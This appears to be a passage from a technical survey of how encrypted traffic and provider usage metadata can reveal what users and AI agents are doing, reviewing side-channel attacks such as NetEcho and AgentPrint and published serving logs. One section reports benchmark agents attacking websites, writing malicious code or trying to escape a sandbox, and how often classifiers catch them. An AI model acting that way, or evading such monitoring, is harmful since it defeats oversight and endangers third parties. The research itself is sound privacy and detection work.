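The API sent GPT-4o's tokens mostly in pairs, but the website separated them again, which gave the observer finer data. Almost all the information about GPT-4o's answers came from sizes. When the classifier had only the number of tokens that arrived together, it did no better than guessing for GPT-4o, but scored 73.3% on the medical questions for DeepSeek's chatbot. Zhang, Wu and colleagues knew of no API except Cloudflare's that padded its stream, so their OpenAI recordings may predate the padding of August 2025.

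Their full system, NetEcho, tries to recover both the question and the answer. It searches the attacker's own past conversations for ones with similar traces, has a language model write text that would fit the observed sizes, and refines its guesses by comparing their traces with the observed one. They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, with a 95% success rate, where success means the recovered text is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. The medical prompts all asked which disease on a list best matched a set of symptoms, so a guess with the right disease and the wrong symptoms might count as a success. The topic results are easier to interpret, but they are closed-world, with none of the unrelated traffic that McDonald and Bar Or included.

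### What totals reveal

The attacks described so far use the size or timing of individual messages. The attack in *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) instead uses the total number of tokens in an answer.

The first example is a model that sorts texts into two classes and explains each choice. The explanations tend to be longer for one class. For instance, Google's Gemma 2 wrote more when it judged that two arguments were not similar. An attacker who knows the task can guess the class by checking whether an answer is longer or shorter than a cut-off adjusted for the length of the input. In 12 such tasks with Gemma 2, the guesses were right 63 to 67% of the time when the sample explanations in the prompt were equally long for both classes. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the samples exaggerated the model's own difference in length between classes. With exaggerated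 samples, the attack on GPT-4o was right 86.9% of the time across five of the tasks, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Unlike a provider, which has the exact token count, a network observer may have to estimate it from how long the answer took. For models on the researchers' own machine, the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987. For GPT-4o over the internet, it was only 0.37 because OpenAI's time per token could more than double. The researchers still guessed the class correctly about 75% of the time by sending their own test requests to track the delays.

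Their second attack identifies the language into which a model is translating. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, use more tokens for some languages than for others. The attack combines the number of bytes per output token with the ratio of output bytes to input bytes. For Tower, a translation model working from English into ten languages, the success rate depended on how many requests the attacker saw:

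| Requests observed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% |
| 10 | 66.3% |
| 30 | 76.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% |

The attack always recognised Chinese, Russian and Korean, but did worst on the Romance languages, which it sometimes confused with one another. It improved with more requests, which is encouraging for a provider that may have thousands from one customer. But the usage record described in the first section has no byte lengths. The hypothetical translation firm's provider could divide the 1,000 output tokens by the letter's 900 tokens. That ratio presumably varies by language too, but Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie did not test it. Both attacks also require the attacker to know the task already, which is one of the things a provider would be trying to find out.

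Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) did try to infer the task in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, and their results allow a direct comparison between totals and sequences. They sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten small models on their own server. The prompts covered six categories: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. For each model, they trained a classifier on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12, repeating this with different splits until every prompt had been used for testing.

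| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% |
| Total volume of the response | 37.1% |
| Rate of the response | 42.2% |
| Packet sizes in the response | 49.1% |
| Request traffic only | 51.7% |
| Timing of the response | 55.4% |
| All response measurements | 67.4% |

(The abstract gives the last figure as 76.7%, which looks like a slip.) With total volume alone, the classifier scored well above guessing but far below its score with the full sequence. Removing the total from a classifier that also had sizes and timing lowered its score by only 0.05 percentage points. The request figure mostly reflects prompt length. Typical encrypted requests ranged from 78 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another. With only ten prompts per category, that range may be peculiar to the prompts used, and the sizes of real customers' requests could overlap far more.

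A provider has the length of the request, the length of the response and the total time. Together these might reveal more than any one of them alone, but Pouryousef and colleagues did not test that combination. Their most accurate attack identified the model behind an answer up to 97.7% of the time, which is no use to a provider because its log already contains the model's name.

### Which of these measurements a provider stores

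Like the OpenAI fields in the first section, the usage figures in Broadcom's *StreamOptions*, the documentation for another API, are totals for the entire request. Records of this kind hold only some of what the attacks need:

| Measurement | Attacks that use it | In a typical usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each message | Weiss and colleagues, McDonald and Bar Or, Zhang, Wu and colleagues | no |
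| Arrival time of each message | McDonald and Bar Or, Zhang, Wu and colleagues | no |
| Total output tokens | Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie | yes, exact |
| Total response time | Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie | yes, or start and end times |
| Length of the input | Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, Pouryousef and colleagues | yes, in tokens |
| Length of the output in bytes | Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie | no |

A provider therefore can't run Whisper Leak or NetEcho on the records it normally keeps. The nearest measured result comes from Pouryousef and colleagues, who got 37 to 52% from volume, rate or request traffic alone, in a closed world of six categories.

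A provider could start logging the length and time of every token, but some of the text could be recovered from that log. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed more than a quarter of the answers they attacked from token lengths alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* raises a similar objection to traffic analysis inside companies, that inferring topics comes too close to the content that a monitoring tool should leave alone. A customer who had paid for zero data retention could reasonably object to a provider keeping the log.

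## AgentPrint: identifying an agent from the pattern of its calls

A chatbot usually makes one model call per answer, so most of the detail in its traffic lies in packet sizes and timings that providers don't normally store. An agent makes many calls per task, and ordinary usage records are enough to show its call graph. If metadata can reveal what any customer is building, it should be most revealing for customers building agents.

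*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why agents are easier to recognise than chatbots. Agents return images and files as well as text, and these vary greatly in size. Agents also work in steps, and each kind of step has its own delay. In the recorded traffic, a diagram-drawing agent sent a description of the layout, sent nothing while an outside service drew it, and then triggered several more requests from the browser. A literature-search agent called a faster service and went straight on to a long summary. A plain-text conversation produced a nearly even flow of traffic.

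### Two call graphs

Suppose someone asks a web-search agent which of two heat pumps is quieter (the token counts and times in this example and the next are invented). The first call contains the instructions and the question, which total 2,400 tokens, and returns a 40-token search request. A second later the agent has three web pages. It makes three calls at once, one to extract the facts from each page, with inputs of 4,000, 9,000 and 15,000 tokens and outputs of about 200 each. When the slowest has finished, a last call takes the three extracts and writes a 600-token answer. The graph splits into three branches after the first call, and they rejoin at the last.

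Research agents repeat this loop until they have enough material. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), the agents visited 70 to 140 web domains for a single question.

A coding agent's graph is usually more of a chain:

| Call | Tokens in | Tokens out | Wait before next call | What the agent does in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
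| 1 | 6,000 | 50 | 0.1 s | reads a file |
| 2 | 9,500 | 600 | 0.1 s | edits the file |
| 3 | 10,200 | 30 | 45 s | runs the tests |
| 4 | 13,000 | 400 | 0.1 s | edits the file again |
| 5 | 13,500 | 30 | 44 s | runs the tests |
| 6 | 13,700 | 150 | – | reports that it has finished |

The provider doesn't have the last column, but it can work out part of it. If the agent resends the whole history with each call, then

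size of tool result ≈ next input − previous input − previous output

The tool returned about 2,770 tokens after call 3 and 170 after call 5. Each result followed a short command and a wait of about 45 seconds. This pattern fits a set of tests that failed and then passed. The subtraction stops working if the agent shortens its history between calls. Even when it works, it doesn't show what the code is for, which could be a payroll system or ransomware.

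The traces a step leaves also depend on where it runs. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent traffic recorded on the machines where the agents ran, includes an example from Claude Code connected to a DeepSeek model. When Claude Code searched the web, most of its traffic went to the model provider, because the provider does the searching. When it fetched a page from a known address, the recording also showed an address lookup and a download from the website. A provider would see the fetch only as a wait followed by a longer input.

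The order of steps also depends on the model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares ten coding agents, built from several models and four scaffolds (the software around the model), by the sequences of actions they take. Some were easy to recognise, but the two hardest to tell apart, based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. So two customers with the same purpose could leave different graphs if they chose different models. The comparison used logs of the agents' actions, which are more detailed than usage metadata.

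### How AgentPrint works

Zhang and colleagues built the AgentPrint attack to recognise agents in encrypted traffic. They tested it on GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people customise with their own instructions, files and tools and can share in a public store. The attacker is again a network observer. OpenAI does not need the attack to identify a GPT, because the web address of each conversation contains the GPT's identifier. It has no such identifier for an agent that a customer builds on its API, so the results matter to a provider only if they also hold for those agents.

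Zhang and colleagues chose 50 of the most popular GPTs. They needed prompts that would make each agent do its special job, because an agent for writing emails may answer a health question in plain text, like any chatbot. They first asked each agent to describe its main functions, imagine situations where someone would need them, and write what that person would ask. An agent called Diagram listed six kinds of diagram it could draw and wrote example prompts for each. The researchers then read the agents' public descriptions and tried out conversations by hand, and learned that one agent needed a PDF and another needed a tattoo's theme, style, size, colour and placement. They revised the prompts to fit and ended up with 150 per agent.

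An automated browser sent the prompts from three machines in Singapore. The researchers divided each recording into 1,800 equal time windows and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each window. This method adds byte counts to the one used in Robust Fingerprinting. A convolutional neural network then learned to classify each recording from its 7,200 numbers.

Its first task was to recognise five behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing a document, making an image, giving the user a link to follow, and answering in plain text. Accuracy was 94.1%. The average F1 score over the five classes was 92.4% according to the main text and 88.9% according to the appendix. The researchers left out web browsing because it often occurred alongside the other behaviours.

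Recognising the individual agent was harder:

| Average F1 score | Only the 50 agents | With other agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between user and ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's traffic | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The second row includes connections to other companies, such as a site the user opens from a link in the answer. A model provider wouldn't see those connections, so the first row is the better guide to what it could do.

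### The open-world test and the chosen prompts

The small drop in the right-hand column is little reason for encouragement, because the test could hardly have produced a large one. It added 428 recordings of 166 other GPTs to 7,311 recordings of the 50, so only about 1 conversation in 18 was with an unfamiliar agent. If the researchers held back a tenth of each set for testing, there were 43 unfamiliar recordings and 731 familiar ones. If the classifier had mistaken all 43 for familiar agents, spread evenly over the 50, each agent would have gained less than one false match on top of its 15 or so recordings. The average F1 score would have fallen from 0.866 to about 0.84 (or to 0.83 if "none of these" counts as a class of its own with a score of zero), which is barely worse than the reported 0.848.

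Unfamiliar agents are also far more common in real use. The top 50 GPTs had accumulated about 48 million conversations by late August 2024, and all 755,297 GPTs had accumulated more than 172 million by October. Roughly seven in ten conversations were therefore with agents outside the top 50.

The prompts probably inflate the result more. The test and training conversations came from the same set of prompts, and nearly all the test conversations made the agent do what distinguishes it. Real users also say thank you, ask for a shorter version or ask something unrelated, and those exchanges would look much the same across agents. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose agents answering in plain text were most often confused. They had already excluded GPTs with no special capability, such as a language teacher that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and discarded plain-text conversations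 with fewer than 500 characters.

They also made some choices that worked against the attack. They gave similar agents identical prompts, varied the prompt lengths, and preferred single exchanges to long conversations, though long conversations would have given the classifier more data. Without recordings of real users, we can't tell which effect is larger. Classifiers trained on automated visits to websites did very badly on real visits, which suggests that AgentPrint's accuracy on real users is well below 87%.

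### Guessing the user's occupation

Someone who could recognise the agents a person uses might work out the person's job. Zhang and colleagues tested this with O*NET, a US government database of 923 occupations and the activities each involves. A language model judged which activities each agent could help with. The researchers put occupations with similar activities into groups, such as medical workers or managers, and ranked the groups by how well they matched the agents a person used. "Top-three accuracy" counts an answer as correct if the person's group is among the first three.

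For the simulated users, one language model described an imaginary working day in each occupation, and another picked the five most useful agents from a list of 55. Top-three accuracy was 73.9% for 3,306 simulated users in the 551 occupations where language models can help with the most work, and 58.9% for 5,538 users across all 923 occupations. The 49 real participants looked at 55 agents in an online survey, chose the ones they would use at work and ranked their favourites. Their top-three accuracy was 69.1%. The researchers did not record the participants' traffic. They swapped agents in the rankings to simulate the mistakes AgentPrint would make.

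Zhang and colleagues write of 12 groups, although they list only 11. Picking three of 12 at random would be right 25% of the time, and three of 11, 27%. But the groups differ greatly in size, so a fairer comparison is with someone who ignores the agents and always names the largest groups:

| | First guess | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, 551 occupations | 41.2% | 63.4% | 73.9% |
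| Always naming the largest groups | 21.2% | 39.2% | 51.7% |
| Real participants | 46.3% | 60.1% | 69.1% |
| Always naming the largest groups | 26.5% | 51.0% | 67.3% |

AgentPrint's 69.1% accuracy for real users is far less impressive than it sounds, because it counts a result as correct if any of three guesses is right. Of the 49 participants, 13 were managers, 12 were technologists and 8 were clerks or service workers. Guessing those three groups every time would be right for 33 people, and AgentPrint was right for about 34. Its advantage is much clearer on the first guess. It also doesn't rely on knowing which groups are largest, which an observer wouldn't necessarily know.

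Another weakness of the simulated result is that the researchers used language models both to match agents to activities and to choose which agents the simulated workers used, so the two may agree because the models represent jobs in similar ways. The researchers withheld O*NET's detailed activities from the model that generated the working days, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The method did best for medical workers, with a correct first guess for 83% of simulated users and 90% of the six real ones, but it never ranked legal workers first.

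### Recognising the task

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded agents, but from a position closer to a provider's: they captured the traffic between each agent and the model, whereas AgentPrint uses only the traffic between the user and the finished service. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites their benchmark as evidence that traffic can reveal a great deal. The 97.7% mentioned earlier for identifying the model is a balanced accuracy (the average recall over the ten models), and the main results table gives 95.7%. When the researchers reworded the prompts, accuracy in a related test fell from 93.2% to 69.5%.

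The task results matter more here. Teams of two to five agents, all using the same small Llama model, worked on ten categories of task, including bargaining, fixing bugs, answering medical exam questions, analysing contracts and writing long reports. Either every agent could talk to every other, or a central planner passed messages between them. The researchers tested the classifier on tasks from the same ten categories that were not in its training data.

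| Information used | Every agent connected | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |
| Timing and order, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent's traffic | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| All agents' traffic | 85.3% | 86.0% |

(The abstract gives a higher figure, up to 90.7%.) The most informative measurement was the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model, which roughly corresponds to the length of each request. A provider knows that length in tokens, so it might be able to identify agents in much the same way, although Pouryousef and colleagues did not test token counts.

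Two details make the result less general. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one layout and tested on the other, even though the model and the tasks were the same. Each category's tasks also came from a single source. All the medical tasks, for example, were questions from one collection of exams, so the classifier may have learned the usual length of an exam question rather than anything about medicine.

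Li and colleagues tested a wider range of work, using 3,114 runs in five scenarios: general questions, assessing scientific evidence, programming and data work, operating applications, and cyberattacks. The best of 13 classifiers identified the scenario correctly 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%. A classifier that always chose general questions, the largest scenario, would be right about a third of the time. The classifiers often confused assessing evidence with answering general questions, since both consist of searching, reading and writing an answer.

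Eight classifiers did worse on single steps. When sorting parts of a run into 47 kinds, such as searching or creating code, they were right 35.5 to 46.2% of the time. Always answering "search" would have been right 25% of the time.

When Li and colleagues retrained eight classifiers on the model calls alone, scenario accuracy was on average 5.6 percentage points higher than with all the traffic. The calls that a provider receives apparently contain most of what the classifiers could use, though the test still relied on packets. The test may also have been too easy, because the 3,114 runs covered only 659 different tasks and the researchers split the data by run. A classifier could therefore have trained on one run of a task and been tested on another.

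### Harmful agents

Of these researchers, only Li and colleagues tested directly for harmful use. In their harmful runs, agents attacked a practice website, wrote malicious code or tried to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. All 13 classifiers were over 90% accurate, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were harmful, so a program that flagged nothing would also have scored 90.4%. Seven of the classifiers missed more than half of the harmful runs.

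Four classifiers caught nearly all the website attacks and none of the malicious code or sandbox escapes. An agent attacking a website produces unusual traffic because it sends scans and attack strings straight to its target, while an agent writing malicious code behaves like any other coding agent. A model provider is in a worse position than these classifiers because it doesn't receive the traffic between the agent and the target. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test for harmful use with model calls alone.

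Some classifiers did much better. Deep Fingerprinting found 17 of the 20 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. If 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, 0.8% of the runs it flagged at those rates would be harmful. With so few test runs, the true share could be several times higher or lower.

### The view from a website

Websites also want to know which agents visit them, mainly to stop agents copying their content. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site and had six web agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, visit it 30 times each. For comparison, they recruited 30 people and ran three ordinary crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically.

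A classifier that used mouse movements, key presses and other actions on the page correctly identified every agent and every human visit. With only the timing of requests, which is the nearest thing to usage metadata, accuracy was 85.7% over a complete visit, but the F1 score was only about 0.30 after the first few requests. Human visitors were the hardest to recognise by timing, with an F1 score of 0.54, because people vary so much.

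All six agents had the same instructions, to visit seven pages in order and do one thing on each. Every run therefore had the same purpose, so the classifier could only have been recognising the product. Kang and colleagues expect its accuracy to decline as companies update their agents, and they didn't test it on new versions or on agents missing from the training data.

### From known agents to unknown ones

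AgentPrint matches a recording of traffic to a GPT, whose public description then reveals what it is for. A language model reviewed 12,432 popular GPTs and judged that opening one would directly reveal the user's occupation for 3,184 of them and the user's state of health for 110. A hospital's private agent has no public description, and if AgentPrint had no earlier recordings of it, the best possible result would be that the traffic matched none of the known agents.

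The test of five behaviours doesn't show whether the classifier could recognise those behaviours in an unfamiliar agent, though any agent might call a service or make an image. Zhang and colleagues divided each agent's recordings between training and testing, so the classifier had already seen every agent in the test and could have recognised the agent, then guessed its usual behaviour. Training on 40 agents and testing on the other ten would rule this out, but nobody in these studies did that. The nearest substitute is the change of layout in the experiment by Pouryousef and colleagues, which lowered the score by 31 percentage points. A new customer's agent may differ in layout, model, instructions and tools all at once.

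A provider can still learn something about an agent it has never seen. The call graph usually shows that the software is an agent, because linked calls with tool requests between them are what make it one. The provider can partly infer the agent's task if it has a distinctive rhythm, as coding does, but can infer much less if the task consists of searching and writing, as much office work does.

The evidence of an agent's field is mostly in data the provider can't see. Jeong and colleagues used the web domains that research agents visited, and the times of the visits, to recover over 73% of what the users' prompts were about, by their own measure of similarity. An agent that visits clinics' websites and patient forums, for example, is probably working on a medical question. The provider would know the domains only if it ran the searches itself, and a list of domains is close to content.

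*Detecting Shadow AI* calls a program a behavioural twin if it behaves exactly like an agent but connects to an ordinary service instead of a model. In its tests, two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. A provider already knows that its customers are using a model, but it has a similar problem judging their intent, because a security company that writes an exploit to test a client's network can behave exactly like a criminal who writes the same exploit to break in.

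## Production logs: what token counts and timing say about an application

Several companies that serve AI models have released records of real requests, with the text removed, to help engineers design faster servers. These records contain much of what a provider could use to guess a customer's purpose. Chats, batch jobs and agents produce clearly different records, but the records differ much less between subjects such as medicine and law. No published study appears to have tested whether anyone can predict a business customer's purpose from records like these.

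### The published records

The largest dataset, released with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The paper calls the platform CompanyX, but two of the researchers work at Chutes, which hosts open-weight models, and the dataset has Chutes in its name. Alibaba's researchers have described its cloud in two papers. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares workloads and clients, and *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how often requests repeat the opening of earlier ones. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a marketplace that sells access to dozens of models worldwide.

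Two sets of logs come from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded the traffic of a regional reseller of OpenAI's models with over 3,000 users in *BurstGPT*. Microsoft itself released records from 2023 and 2024. The 2023 set has 8,819 coding requests and 19,366 conversation requests, according to *FleetOpt* (2026). *Mooncake* (2024) describes the system behind the chatbot Kimi and comes with an hour of its requests. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected coding-agent logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily research.

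| Records | Requests | Period | Released besides times and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon and colleagues | 6.12 billion | 12 months | account, model, endpoint, server, delay before the first token, cached tokens |
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.54 billion | 4 months | statistical profiles of clients in place of the records |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | 1.48 billion | 4 months | model |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 10.3 million | 213 days | chat or API, model |
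| Zhu and colleagues | 357,161 | about 8 months | user, session, model, cached tokens, tool calls |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | about 260,000 | 2-hour samples | conversation links, hashes of blocks of text |
| *Mooncake* | 35,600 | 1 hour | hashes of blocks of text |
| Azure, 2023 | 28,185 | about an hour for the coding part | coding or conversation |

None of these datasets records what each customer was building. Alibaba's gateway sorts requests from the company's own chatbot into text, files, images and web search, but it puts all requests from business customers into one category, "API". These customers' programs assemble the whole request before sending it, so the kind of job it belongs to isn't visible at the gateway.

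### Input and output length

A long input with a short output suggests that the model is reading, and a short input with a long output suggests that it is writing. Nixon and colleagues illustrate this with three popular models. Requests to MiniMax-M2.5, which they say people use heavily for coding and agents, had long inputs and short outputs. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had the highest ratio of output to input. DeepSeek-V3.2, used mainly for chat and role-play, was close to the platform average. The lengths are consistent with these uses but don't confirm them, because the data contain no prompts and the uses are background knowledge about the models.

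Length can vary greatly even within one type of task. The figures below come from four sets of records that researchers describe as coding. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) reports the Azure figures, and *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports most of the others.

| Coding records | Mean input tokens | Mean output tokens | Requests per session |
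|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 2,556 | 23 | – |
| Alibaba sample | 5,700 | – | 1.6 |
| Agents on SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing | 22,000 | – | 46.8 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 154,000 | 523 | 83.4 |

The 23 output tokens in Azure's coding records are about a line of code, which fits an editor that completes what a programmer is typing. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex resend a long history at every step, so someone who had learned to recognise coding from the Azure records would miss them. That person might also mistake a document classifier for a code editor, because both read a few thousand tokens and write only a few.

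Token counts also vary with the type of coding. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) divided the logs of software-engineering agents into episodes of work. The median episode of restructuring existing code used 835,000 tokens, compared with 166,000 for miscellaneous tasks. A provider would have to count cached tokens to see this difference, because nearly 95% of the tokens were cached input and only 0.38% were uncached input or output.

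Output length depends partly on the model. In Alibaba's records of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning was on average about four times as long as the answer, so a customer who switches to a reasoning model can produce several times as many output tokens for the same task. Prompt templates and fixed output formats also affect length. Xiang and colleagues think this is why they found only a weak correlation between input and output length, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues had reported a roughly linear relationship for ChatGPT.

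Typical lengths also change over time. On Chutes, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 within a year. *AGFT* (2025) found that the mix of request shapes on Azure changed drastically between 2023 and 2024. A classifier trained on last year's customer data would therefore need new examples, as the website classifiers did.

### What the subject adds

Zhang, Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a request's length reveals its subject. They sorted 100,000 requests into ten categories by prompt text. Google's text classifier labelled an initial batch of 20,000 from the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and the researchers trained a small language model on those labels to sort the full sample. They don't report how accurate the labels are.

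Input lengths fell into three patterns:

- Programming and commerce had one broad hump with a long tail.
- Law, health, finance, science and social conversation had sharp spikes at a few exact lengths, above a thin spread of other lengths.
- Writing, entertainment and role-play were spread over a wide range with no clear peak.

Output lengths were similar in all ten categories, mostly under 300 tokens, but in some categories they varied with input length. For programming, the median output peaked at about 950 tokens when the input was around 1,100, and for law at about 620 when the input was around 750. For social conversation, the median stayed at about 140 whatever the input length.

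So length can help separate programming from conversation, but law, health and finance share the same general pattern. The spikes may come from individual customers rather than from the subjects. A customer that sends the same template thousands of times, with only a name or number changed, would produce a spike at the template's length. The researchers removed all links to users, so their data can't show how many customers are behind each spike. If there are only a few, the spikes would help a provider recognise a customer it already knows, but not guess the field of a new one.

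### Repeated openings

A high share of cached input shows that requests begin with the same text as earlier ones, commonly because a conversation resends its earlier messages or an automated job repeats the customer's instructions. Wang, Han and colleagues found that these two uses can produce similar totals. With an unlimited cache, Alibaba's chatbot could have reused results from earlier requests for 62% of the blocks of calculations it needed, and its API service for 54%.

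The chatbot and the API differ in how requests follow one another. Nearly half the chatbot's text requests continued an earlier conversation, compared with 0.08% of API requests, and single-turn requests accounted for 97% of the reuse on the API. In 80% of cases, the chatbot reused text within ten minutes and the API within ten seconds, because a program can send its next request without waiting for a person to read the answer.

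Coding agents read the highest share of their input tokens from the cache, which Zhu and colleagues measured at 95.7% overall. At the median step, the model read 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new ones and wrote 214. Most cache misses happened when a person paused so long before giving the next instruction that the provider had already deleted the stored history.

The share therefore depends partly on the provider's own system. It falls if the provider deletes stored text sooner or spreads a customer's requests over several servers with separate caches. An average share is also easy to misread. On Chutes, most requests reused either nearly all of their input or almost none, so a customer's 50% share might be an average over two quite different applications rather than a sign that each request is half repeated.

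When records have no conversation identifiers, token counts can partly replace them. Nixon and colleagues looked for an earlier request A that could have come just before request B, using the rule

input(A) + output(A) < input(B)

They searched the user's ten most recent unmatched requests, kept those with the same model and endpoint, and chose the one that left the smallest gap. In a chat, that gap is presumably the user's new message, just as it was the tool's result for the coding agent. The rule is plausible for one person's chat, but they had no true conversation links to check it against.

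Both *Mooncake* and Wang, Han and colleagues recorded repetition more precisely by hashing blocks of text, the technique OpenAI recommends for usernames. In *Mooncake*, a block's hash depends on everything before it, so two requests share a hash only if they are identical through the end of that block. A provider that kept the hashing method could hash a known prompt and look for customers who use it, so hashes can reveal much more about content than token counts do.

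### Daily rhythm and bursts

Chat traffic tends to follow people's working days. In the records of Wang, Chen and colleagues, conversations peaked on weekdays and during working hours, while API requests came in dense, irregular blocks. However, a daily rhythm may not be a reliable way to tell whether people or programs are generating the traffic.

The daily pattern of requests doesn't reliably show whether people or programs are sending them. The marketplace that Zhang, Huang and colleagues studied had no pronounced daily cycle in its request volume, which they attributed to its customers being all over the world. Traffic from a single customer could be just as flat if its app is popular on several continents or if it runs a program all night. Automated requests might also follow working hours, for example if a company schedules a report for nine every morning or runs a program whenever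 an employee saves a document.

Bursts are also ambiguous. Researchers usually measure them with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the mean gap. It is 1 for requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and higher for requests that bunch together. Xiang and colleagues found that role-play requests, which usually involve a person, were not bursty on the day they examined. Requests to their largest general-purpose model were bursty for two days and then calm later in the week. They suspect that programs submitting batches caused the bursts.

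But people who use a tool in short spells also produce bursts. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that an Azure trace with 8,819 requests averaged 152 a minute but reached 632 in the busiest minute. Microsoft's 2023 release contains exactly 8,819 coding requests, so the bursts probably came from programmers' editors. Requests to DeepSeek-R1 on Alibaba were not bursty, partly because many belonged to conversations, where each message typically came about 100 seconds after the previous one.

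A task can continue after a long gap in activity. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 178,799 sessions from one day of real agent use and found that many had gaps of minutes or hours between steps. A provider that treated every ten-minute gap as the end of a task would split some tasks into several and underestimate how long the customer's agents work.

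### A few large clients

The patterns above are clearer for one client than for a whole service. Xiang and colleagues examined 2,412 clients of a small Alibaba model over 48 hours. The largest clients' request rates varied a lot, but their burstiness and token lengths stayed fairly stable. One client of an image model sent only images of about 1,200 tokens for a whole day. Such stable patterns could help a provider notice when an account starts doing something new, even if the provider never knew what the account did before.

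The 29 largest of the 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A provider could account for most of its traffic by asking those 29 customers what they do, but a rare harmful customer could easily be among the other 2,383. Other services are less concentrated. For DeepSeek-R1, the top ten of 25,913 clients sent about half of the requests.

### The closest test of prediction

To test whether a provider could predict a customer's purpose, researchers would need records from many customers and a reliable account of what each was building. They would train a classifier on some customers and test it on the others. The published studies only describe how known groups differ on average, which doesn't show how often a guess about a new customer would be right.

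The closest test, *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026), studied individual chat users. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which scrambled internet addresses stand in for users. Chen used each person's first 20 requests to try to separate people for whom at least a fifth of requests were medical from people who never asked about medicine. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a random member of the first group above a random member of the second, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

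| Information about the 20 requests | Score |
|---|---|
| Length of the user's messages | 0.54 |
| How often a router chose the stronger model | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.72 |
| How often a router labelled the subject "health" | 0.92 |

A router is software that reads each request and picks a model to answer it, often to save money. Its choices can remain in a log after the text has gone, but they depend on the text, as the safety verdicts in the first section do. The only row that doesn't depend on a program reading the prompts is the first, and it is barely better than guessing. (The last row is an upper estimate, because the same router had helped to select the requests that were checked for medical content.)

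This result is discouraging, but a provider would also have metadata that Chen did not use, including output length, timing and caching. People who chat about medicine also chat about other things, while a business may send thousands of similar requests. A language model assigned the medical labels, and only about 70% were correct, which probably lowered the scores. Length also did much better for some other subjects, scoring 0.78 for harassment and 0.75 for sexual content on single requests from a different collection.

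### Five invented customers

The customers and figures below are invented to show how a provider might reason. The cache-hit share is the proportion of input tokens that came from the cache. The weekend ratio is the average number of requests on a weekend day divided by the average on a weekday.

| Customer | Requests per hour when active | Median input tokens | Median output tokens | Cache-hit share | Weekend ratio |
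|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: support chat | 600 | 2,600 | 160 | 72% | 0.6 |
| B: overnight document classification | 9,000 | 3,200 | 4 | 38% | 0.1 |
| C: coding agent | 1,200 | 85,000 | 210 | 95% | 0.3 |
| D: translation service | 1,500 | 2,400 | 1,250 | 50% | 0.9 |
| E: synthetic-data generator | 1,800 | 2,400 | 1,300 | 50% | 1.0 |

The request rate is the least useful column, because it was the only thing that varied a lot for Alibaba's largest clients. The input lengths of A, B, D and E don't help much either, because the longest is only 1.33 times the shortest, while the average input of one Alibaba workload changed by a factor of 1.63 in a single day.

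Customer C stands out for its very long, almost entirely cached inputs and short outputs. This pattern suggests an agent, but a service that answers questions about one 200-page contract could have the same medians. The two could be told apart from individual records. An agent's input grows at every step as it adds tool results, and many steps follow within seconds, whereas the contract stays the same length and a person needs time to read each answer. If the customer is running an agent, long waits between calls might suggest that it is running tests, but an agent that does office work could also have them.

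Customer B receives four output tokens per document, which is enough for a label. Its requests arrive between one and five in the morning, so probably nobody is waiting for an answer, and the application is unlikely to be a code-completion editor. It could still be grading exams, filtering job applications or checking invoices for fraud. The provider would also need to know where the customer is, because two in the morning in London is ten in the morning in Singapore in winter.

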